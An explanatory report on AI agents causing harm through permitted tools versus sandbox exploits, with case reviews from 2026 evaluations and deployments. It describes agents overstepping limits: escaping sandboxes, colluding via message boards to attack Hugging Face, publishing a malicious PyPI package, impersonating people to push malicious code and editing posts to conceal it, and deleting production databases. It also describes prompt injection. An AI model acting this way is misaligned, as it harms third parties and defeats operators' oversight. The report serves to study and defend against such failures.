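# Harm from AI agents that use permitted tools, compared with harm from agents that exploit bugs

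## Permission, assignment and isolation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a shell command, a web form, an email sender or a database query. Developers provide tools so that agents can finish work instead of describing it. An agent that can issue refunds or update customer records can also refund the wrong person or overwrite the wrong record.

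An agent can cause harm by exploiting a bug in the software that contains it and reaching systems its operators had blocked it from. It can also cause harm by using its tools as designed, but on a target or at a time that nobody had in mind when giving it the tools. A patch can fix the bug, but a delete function that works has no bug to patch, so catching harm from permitted tools depends on tests before release, checks on individual calls, and monitoring of the agent's actions.

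### How a tool call becomes an effect

A language model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that defines the arguments it takes. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the harness performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns something other than a tool request. The model receives the schema and the result, but never the code that performs the operation.

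When an agent writes and runs its own code, developers can confine that code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, describes the harness and the sandbox as separate components, with the harness calling the sandbox as it would any other tool. A sandbox confines only the code that runs inside it, so when the harness sends a request to a mail server or a payment service, the sandbox does not limit the effect there.

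Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two formulas. At step t the model f produces an action a from the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and observations, and any stored memory M:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

The action then changes the environment E, and an observation comes back:

(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t−1}, a_t)

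The sign ~ means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to different calls. The model affects the environment only through a_t, so a check on calls can in principle come before every effect. The observation becomes part of the record that the model uses to choose its next action. If the observation is an email from a stranger, the stranger's words help determine the agent's next call.

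### The sets P and D

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, a study of agents that share infrastructure, separates two things that people often run together. Technical permission is what the platform will let the agent do, and access-control software enforces it. Assignment is what someone asked or authorized the agent to do, and only process, review and convention enforce that. Write P for the set of permitted actions and D for the set of assigned ones. Harmful actions then fall into three classes:

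- An isolation break reaches an action outside P by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox or its access controls.
- An unassigned action lies inside P but outside D. The platform allows it and the assignment does not.
- An assigned but harmful action lies inside both sets and does damage anyway.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Suggest which emails I could delete." The harness holds a key to the user's mailbox and offers tools for listing, reading, sending and deleting messages, plus a sandbox where the agent can run small scripts to sort them. P contains everything those tools can do in that mailbox. D contains listing, reading, sorting and replying to the user with suggestions.

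| What the agent does | In P? | In D? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the inbox and replies with a list of 200 messages | Yes | Yes | No harm; the task as given |
| Deletes the 200 messages itself | Yes | No | Unassigned action |
| Exploits a bug in the sandbox to get into the company's mail archive | No | No | Isolation break |
| Deletes the 200 messages after the user replies "fine, delete them", and with them the only copy of a lease | Yes | Yes | Assigned but harmful action |

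The deletion calls in the second and fourth rows can be identical. Between them, the user sent one short reply, which changed D but not P. The mail server checks the key and accepts the calls in both cases. Siu and colleagues give a similar example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is routine cleanup or destruction of data depending on who gave it and why. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, and that inspecting the action alone cannot show whether it is secure.

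Kanchi counts an unassigned action as a violation only if it changes something. This lets a program find violations in a log without guessing at anyone's intent, but it leaves out reading. An agent that opens a folder of medical letters while looking for old newsletters has gone outside its assignment, even though it has changed nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out many of the standard principles of computer security, lists the unauthorized release of information first among three kinds of security violation, ahead of modification and denial of use.

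Kanchi also assumes that D lies wholly inside P, but it may not. A user may ask for a deletion when the agent's key only permits reading. Normally the call fails. If the agent then finds and uses a flaw to get past the refusal, it commits an isolation break, even though the user asked for the deletion.

D is much harder to determine than P. P is recorded in configuration files and key scopes, while D may be given in a single sentence. Siu and colleagues list what a perfect check on assignment would need to know: which inputs led to the action, where those inputs came from, and what objective the action serves. They concede that none of this is explicit anywhere, so a defender has to infer it from the workings of a neural network. Kanchi avoids this problem by giving every agent a written record of the resources it is responsible for, but a person using an agent to tidy an inbox writes no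 such record.

### Why P is wider than D

Administrators grant broad permissions by role and seldom revise them, while assignments come with each task and, in Kanchi's description, change hourly. For example, an agent working on a ticket about one pipeline may use a service account that can cancel any job in the project on a software build system. People also have permissions that are broader than their assignments. If an engineer with access to live systems restarts another team's service unasked, the engineer has caused an incident even though no software prevented it, and change managers call this an unauthorized change.

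The classic answer is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Under it, the mailbox agent would have a read-only key, so the mail server would reject the unassigned deletion in the table.

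Kanchi thinks organizations of any size cannot apply least privilege to each task, because none of them re-issues its access policies for every ticket. On this view, shared systems ordinarily have a gap between P and D, and telling people to configure their permissions properly does not remove it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified part of the problem, observing that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design but permissions that change while programs run are not. If an owner withdraws access to a file that someone is using, the system must either let that person keep using data the owner now considers sensitive or cut them off mid-task.

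Still, Kanchi's claim seems too strong for simple jobs, where a read-only key takes little work to set up. Comparing each call with the assignment before the call runs can also narrow the gap, without changing any permissions. Kanchi tests a check like this, which depends on someone having written the assignment in a form that software can read.

Default settings in agent software widen P further. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes a capability gate, which decides what tools are available to the agent, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call with specific values may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit). All of them had capability gates, but none had a mandatory authorization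 check on the values by default. A schema checks only the form of a call, so it would reject a refund whose amount is a word but accept a well-formed refund to an account that should not receive one. Under such defaults, P contains roughly every well-formed call to every available tool. The finding applies only to the defaults, since developers can add the missing check themselves and Stripe's customers can restrict what their keys may do.

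### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A wide P does no damage until something leads the agent to use it. One way this happens is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had installed a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory, and had given it a licence to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One day a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the billing information was lost.

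Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the licence and the user who invoked it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The user had no permission to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file on the user's behalf. The compiler was therefore a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to misuse it by someone without that authority.

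The fatal write was inside P because the operating system allowed it. It was outside D, even though the user asked for it, because the user had no authority over the billing file and so had none to pass on. A request puts an action into D only to the extent that the requester has the right to ask for that action.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no token for the billing file could not have given the compiler one.

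Prompt injection is text that someone plants in what an agent reads in order to redirect what the agent does. Suppose one message in the inbox comes from a stranger and includes a line instructing any assistant that reads it to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. If the agent complies, the sending tool works as built, the mail server accepts the key, and the statements leave. The stranger never had access to the mailbox. The agent had it and used it for the stranger, and *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the comparison with the confused deputy for this reason. ("Indirect" means that the attacker never deals with the model and only leaves text where the agent will find it.)

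The fit is imperfect in one respect, which makes the agent's position worse. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart inside the database engine. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. David C therefore regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. He advises using ordinary deterministic software to limit what the system can do once it has gone wrong. He passes on one such rule, that while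 a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule is close in spirit to Hardy's tokens, but it is restrictive. An agent cleaning up an inbox would lose the power to delete whenever it opened a stranger's message, and in many inboxes most messages come from strangers.

A user may legitimately ask an agent to "follow the steps in the attached file", and a filter that blocks all instructions in documents would block that request too. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. By this definition, an injected call to an ordinary tool is an unassigned action. Planted text could also lead an agent to exploit a sandbox bug, which would be an isolation break, so the cause of an action does not determine its class.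 Unassigned actions can also occur without an attacker. Kanchi excluded prompt injection from the experiments and still recorded agents interfering with work that belonged to others.

### Borderline cases

The definitions are harder to apply when a sandbox has an opening that its owners don't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that had live internet access, although the company and its testing partner both believed they did not. This report takes P to mean what the platform will in fact let the agent do, so P included the internet and the agents left through an open path. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models, in an incident disclosed the same month, had no direct access and got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, which makes that step an isolation break. Although a platform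 with an exploitable bug also "lets" the agent out in a sense, the bug defeats the access rules in force, whereas a misconfiguration is a mistake in the rules themselves, which the software applies faithfully.

Credentials left within an agent's reach raise a similar question. In an early design of its hosted service, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the service's access tokens, so an attacker who planted text only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The company later moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Reading a file in its own container is inside P for the agent. When the agent then presents the token to some service, the service accepts it as valid. Every control has worked as designed and the agent has exploited no bug, so both steps count as unassigned actions unless the task called for them. Many security teams would file this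 under compromised credentials, a category that Kanchi excludes, and that label may be more useful for investigating a theft. If the agent had to exploit a bug to reach the token, whatever the token opens remains outside P, because exploiting a bug does not give the agent permission.

The hardest case is an agent that has permission to use the network and attacks somebody else's flawed system over it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported this from its own security tests in the summer of 2026. According to the legal news service Out-Law News, its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what was off limits there. Opening a connection to a stranger's server is inside P. The attack may well exploit a bug, but the bug is in the stranger's defences, and the agent's own sandbox stays intact. The attack is therefore an unassigned action for the agent's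 operator but an ordinary break-in for the victim, who can patch the bug when the operator cannot. The server is outside D even though nobody had put it off limits, because the institute had no authority over it to lend. The same reasoning applied to the Tymshare billing file.

### Classifying steps

A single episode can include steps of several classes, so each step is classified separately. The mailbox agent, for example, first reads the inbox, as assigned. It then follows the planted instruction and forwards the bank statements, which is an unassigned action. Finally, it exploits a bug in the sandbox and gets into the company's mail archive, which is an isolation break. Anyone who labels the whole episode a sandbox escape will patch the sandbox, but the agent will forward the bank statements again when it reads the next planted message, because that step doesn't depend on the bug. Siu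 and colleagues also want a check at every step, arguing that one violation contaminates the context from which all later actions follow.

The rule is weak when harm comes from a combination of steps. A user might ask an agent to summarize the week's mail in a note, and the next day ask it to share the notes folder with a colleague. Both requests are legitimate and the agent does as told, but together the two steps disclose a medical appointment to the colleague. Kanchi cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that approving each action separately does not guarantee that the whole sequence is authorized. Such cases count as assigned but harmful actions because every step lies inside both P and D, so investigators have to look at the sequence.

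## The evaluation incidents of 2026, sorted by route

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that agents they were testing had acted on outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to escape their sandbox. In every other case where the route is known, a way out was already open, by mistake or on purpose, and the harm came from actions the agents had not been assigned.

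Most of the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text, the flag. The assignment D therefore includes an attack, though only on machines built for the exercise. Testers usually run these exercises without classifiers because they want to measure the agent's full ability. Classifiers are models that label actions as acceptable or not, and released products use them to block misuse.

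### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and datasets. OpenAI named the benchmark being run as ExploitGym in its first disclosure on 21 July, and its technical report of 26 August confirms this. Anthropic instead named CyberGym, a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, in a footnote to its July report. According to OpenAI's technical report, CyberGym was one of the agents' targets. They took over a copy that someone was running on a commercial cloud service and downloaded private CyberGym files, which may explain the mix-up.

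ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each requiring a working exploit of a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package server with internet access. Agents had begun misusing this server during training runs in May, two months before the break-in.

| Date | What the agents did | Class |
|---|---|---|
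| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on the package server, using a login that OpenAI had given them for installing software | Unassigned action |
| 13 May | In a training run with internet access, tried a stranger's leaked Hugging Face login while looking for a missing file | Unassigned action |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet | Isolation break |
| 26 June – 4 July | Used another flaw to become administrators of the server, which later crashed under their activity | Isolation break |
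| 8 July | Started a new message board by writing messages into folder names | Unassigned action |
| 8–9 July | Exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet again | Isolation break |
| 10–13 July | Used leaked logins and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its systems | Isolation break, continued |

Agents used leaked Hugging Face logins in both May and July, but the two uses belong to different classes. The 13 May training run had internet access through a filtered web cache, so trying the login was inside P. In July, the agents had reached the internet through a flaw, so everything they did there was outside P.

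OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they did not need to exploit a bug to set up the message board. After the server crashed, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board, because the server still let them create folders without a login. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the findings, places these boards "at the heart of this incident", since agents used them to share leaked logins and attack methods. The agents' misuse of a package server function thus did much to turn separate isolation breaks into a joint attack, and fixing the server's bugs had not removed that function.

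The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also read production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They used leaked logins for four accounts on four other services. By 19 July, agents in separate runs had administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model, never meant for release, carried out most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of its attacks and copied some private evaluation data to a public page.

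Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the July message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

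Wijk and colleagues explain the attack on Hugging Face differently than OpenAI first did. OpenAI wrote in July that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI agreed in its August summary and added that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

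### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Its 30 July report described three incidents among 141,006 runs, and in August the company found a fourth that its first search had missed. Anthropic gave a fuller account on 9 September. All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, built. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

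| Model | Runs | What it did | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems ran the package; the model entered a security vendor's live database |
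| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access until the model stopped by itself |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | No more severe than the others, in Anthropic's preliminary view |

None of these models had to break out of a sandbox to get online. The machine in the Opus 4.7 exercise was already online. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside its exercise, which worked as issued. The models used flaws only later, in the victims' systems, where they took advantage of weak passwords, pages that required no login and other basic weaknesses. Anthropic and Irregular considered these steps unassigned actions.

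The Mythos 5 run relied on few security flaws. A document in the exercise mentioned a Python package that the fictional company's staff would install but that did not yet exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Eventually a free email provider gave it an address, PyPI accepted its upload, and 15 systems that routinely install new packages installed this one. All of these services worked as they would for any customer. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors who scan new packages in isolated environments. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into the vendor's database. PyPI removed the package within about an hour.

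Anthropic could not authorize the attack on the real company with the matching name, because it had no more authority over that company's systems than the Tymshare user had over the billing file. This holds even though the prompt called for an attack on a company of that name and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

Opus 4.7 reasoned differently. It recognized that the company was real, then assumed it was in scope, partly because of the name and partly because the exercise network could reach it. In the terms used here, it inferred D from P. An agent that reasons this way treats every misconfiguration as permission, and the more access it has, the more it will believe it has been asked to do.

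Agents may also use open paths more often than they exploit bugs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a later check of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

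### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately left the path open so that the agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, it counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

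Most of the 19 actions were part of a long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent real people files, some containing malicious code, and planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

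AISI's sandbox held throughout, and the institute reports that no agent tried to break out of it. The agent opened an account on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, proposed a code change and messaged a stranger. Anyone on the web can do these things, so they were unassigned actions. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, so GitHub too had a gap between what its software accepted and what its rules allowed. The agent also used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. This defeated a control, but one that belonged to GitHub and had no part in containing the agent.

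### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and complete them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The agent submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

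The form worked as designed, so the submission was inside P. Whether it was inside D is less obvious. It seems better to call the submission unassigned, because Anthropic had no right to send the police false information. Judged by the instruction alone, it would count as assigned but harmful, because the job, as Anthropic describes it, did not rule out submitting forms, and sending a tip is the natural example task on a page built to collect them. Haiku 4.5 therefore had to recognize for itself that it should not send an example tip to a murder inquiry.

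The tip came to light alongside Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic sorts the behaviour in that report into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
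- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and rated the behaviour as significantly less severe than the incidents in its July and September reports.

Judging from the short descriptions, the first three kinds are unassigned actions, although in the first and third the agent also got past a control that belonged to someone else. The fourth concerns the agent's own restrictions. Getting round the fetch tool's limits was a small isolation break if they were there to keep the agent away from certain addresses, but a permitted detour if they only governed the form of an address. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. *Anthropic Says Claude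 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the route for tests, but customers who want an agent to fill in web forms cannot cut off its web access.

### Google and Meta

Google's case is known mainly through statements to the press. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) relays what Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge. In a security test that Irregular ran in May, Gemini found public information online, guessed credentials and got into the websites of three real companies, which it mistook for part of the test. Adkins said the model stopped in all three instances and "acted appropriately". Google called the incident mistaken identity and disclosed it only after the Wall Street Journal approached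 the company.

*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner, although its headline calls it an escape. If that explanation is right, Gemini left by an open path and the three logins were unassigned actions, like those in Anthropic's cases. Even if Gemini was mistaken about whose website it was, the logins are still outside D, though the mistake bears on the separate question of how much the model is to blame.

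Bot Mutiny also mentions a similar incident at Meta in connection with Irregular, without describing any steps. Meta's case therefore cannot be sorted.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the prompts had told the models that they were offline, capture-the-flag exercises often include realistic details, and the models arguably had good reason to think that what they found was part of a simulation. The remedy would be to configure the machines properly. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped when it realized that its target was real.

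By September, Anthropic had found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company also wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

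The evidence for the change came largely from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers first showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognize signs of a real system. During the attack, however, its written reasoning clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

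The researchers then restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. At the point just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, they added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of reruns.

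These results are hard to square with an innocent mistake. If Mythos 5 had continued only because of a sincere belief about where it was, it should have slowed down once it doubted that belief. Its beliefs did have some effect, since it stopped when given the outright statement. But it seems to have needed near certainty that the harm was real before it would stop, whereas a careful human tester would continue only if almost sure that nothing real was being harmed. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments are limited because the reruns start in the middle of a harmful course of action and other models graded most of the outputs.

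Of the other two models in the July report, Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal model stopped its attack, but this looks less reassuring than it did in July because the model continued in most reruns.

The incidents elsewhere are also evidence against blaming a false statement in the prompt. AISI had not told its agents that they were offline, and Mythos 5 still attacked real people's projects. In a number of runs, a different mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI remains unsure when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

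There is less doubt that the OpenAI agents knew they were acting out of scope. One of them wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and continued in order to reach its goal. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack had picked up, over 90% quickly joined it, although they realized that it was out of scope and unethical. Impossible tasks contributed to this behavior. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

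The two readings conflict less than Anthropic's July wording suggested. An operational failure makes P wider than the operators intended, and an alignment failure leads the agent to act outside D once it has the chance. Anthropic still believes, very likely correctly, that properly isolating the machines would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation doesn't help when the operators intended the access, as they did at AISI. They relied on the model to stay within its assignment and on strangers to notice when it didn't.

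METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, not on an investigation of the incidents.

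### Limits as claims and limits as instructions

A prompt can set a limit by describing the environment ("you have no internet access"), which is a claim about P, or by giving an instruction ("do not contact any machine except those named here"), which sets a boundary on D. Anthropic's prompts set limits only by describing the environment. When the description turned out to be false, the models had no rule left to follow, and the description gave them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction would have applied regardless of how the network was configured. In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. AISI had also given no instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

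Testers should therefore write limits as instructions, whatever they believe about the network. This takes little effort, and some evidence supports it. In reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the message came right before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. Without it, the model never stopped. OpenAI reports a larger effect. In preliminary experiments with its production harness and a production system prompt that encourages agents to stay within bounds, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt at once, so the prompt's wording may explain only part of the drop.

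The effect of a scope instruction also weakens as the model keeps working. Mythos 5 stopped in 55% of reruns when one turn of its own work came between the scope message and the action, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents. A limit stated before the first action might work better than a reminder to a model that is already attacking something. However, Mythos 5 was also the most willing of the tested models to act against out-of-scope parties in Anthropic's later simulations, which include an exercise that cannot be solved within its stated scope.

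Better wording would probably have made little difference to the OpenAI agents' behavior. One of them understood the assignment correctly, noting that its task was to exploit the assigned target and not Hugging Face. It paused, and then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A harness could repeat the limit before every call, but Mythos 5 carried on in one rerun out of ten even directly after the reminder, and a run of more than a thousand calls gives an agent many chances to do the same.

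## Data destroyed by deployed agents with valid access

Agents have destroyed users' data during everyday work, with no attacker or security test involved. In the best-documented case, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. After the data was recovered, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave an account for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts identify the credential as a Railway API token. Some retellings misidentify it, including Smith (2026), *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*,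 which calls it an AWS key. An AWS key would give access to Amazon's cloud instead of Railway's.

On Friday 24 April, the agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's API accepted the token and, without requiring confirmation, immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using.

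Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. But Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

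Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment, and notes that Crane's token covered the whole account. A token for staging alone would have put the production volume outside P. But these tokens restrict only where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that users log into through Railway. Crane needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else, so the complaint seems correct on that point. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to set up a token on Railway gave it more access than the work required.

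When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about such details because they come from the chatbot itself. Anthropic was similarly cautious about Claude's statements about its own beliefs in the evaluation incidents. The agent's account of guessing is plausible, but the request, which both companies describe in the same way, is firmer evidence. Nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent exploited no bug, so its use of the token and the deletion were both unassigned actions.

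### Other deletions

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post, the only source for the case. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the production database. The command reset all 22 tables, and the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources. Comparing the versions was a reasonable part of the job and the call was well formed, but the wrong address made it destructive.

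The loss reported in September 2026 is also known only from the account of one developer, who had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") reports that the developer told the agent to leave the original files alone, and that ten earlier tasks had gone well. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live project, and the script followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 7,332 files from the old copy and 48,218 of the developer's working files. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes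 the original Reddit post as deleted.

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, which documents ancient inscriptions, reportedly lost about 15% of its archive permanently because of an agent's mistake. *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a post on the blog The CyberSec Guru, bases its account on one user's report. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code was clearing an application's cache on a Linux system that ran inside Windows. An error in its command left the target folder's name empty, so the command deleted whatever it could reach, including files on the Windows drives. Linux systems of this type have access to the Windows drives by default, so the command did not need to escape a sandbox, although the blog describes it as an escape. When the agent noticed the damage and tried to stop the deletion, a safety classifier blocked the attempt twice.

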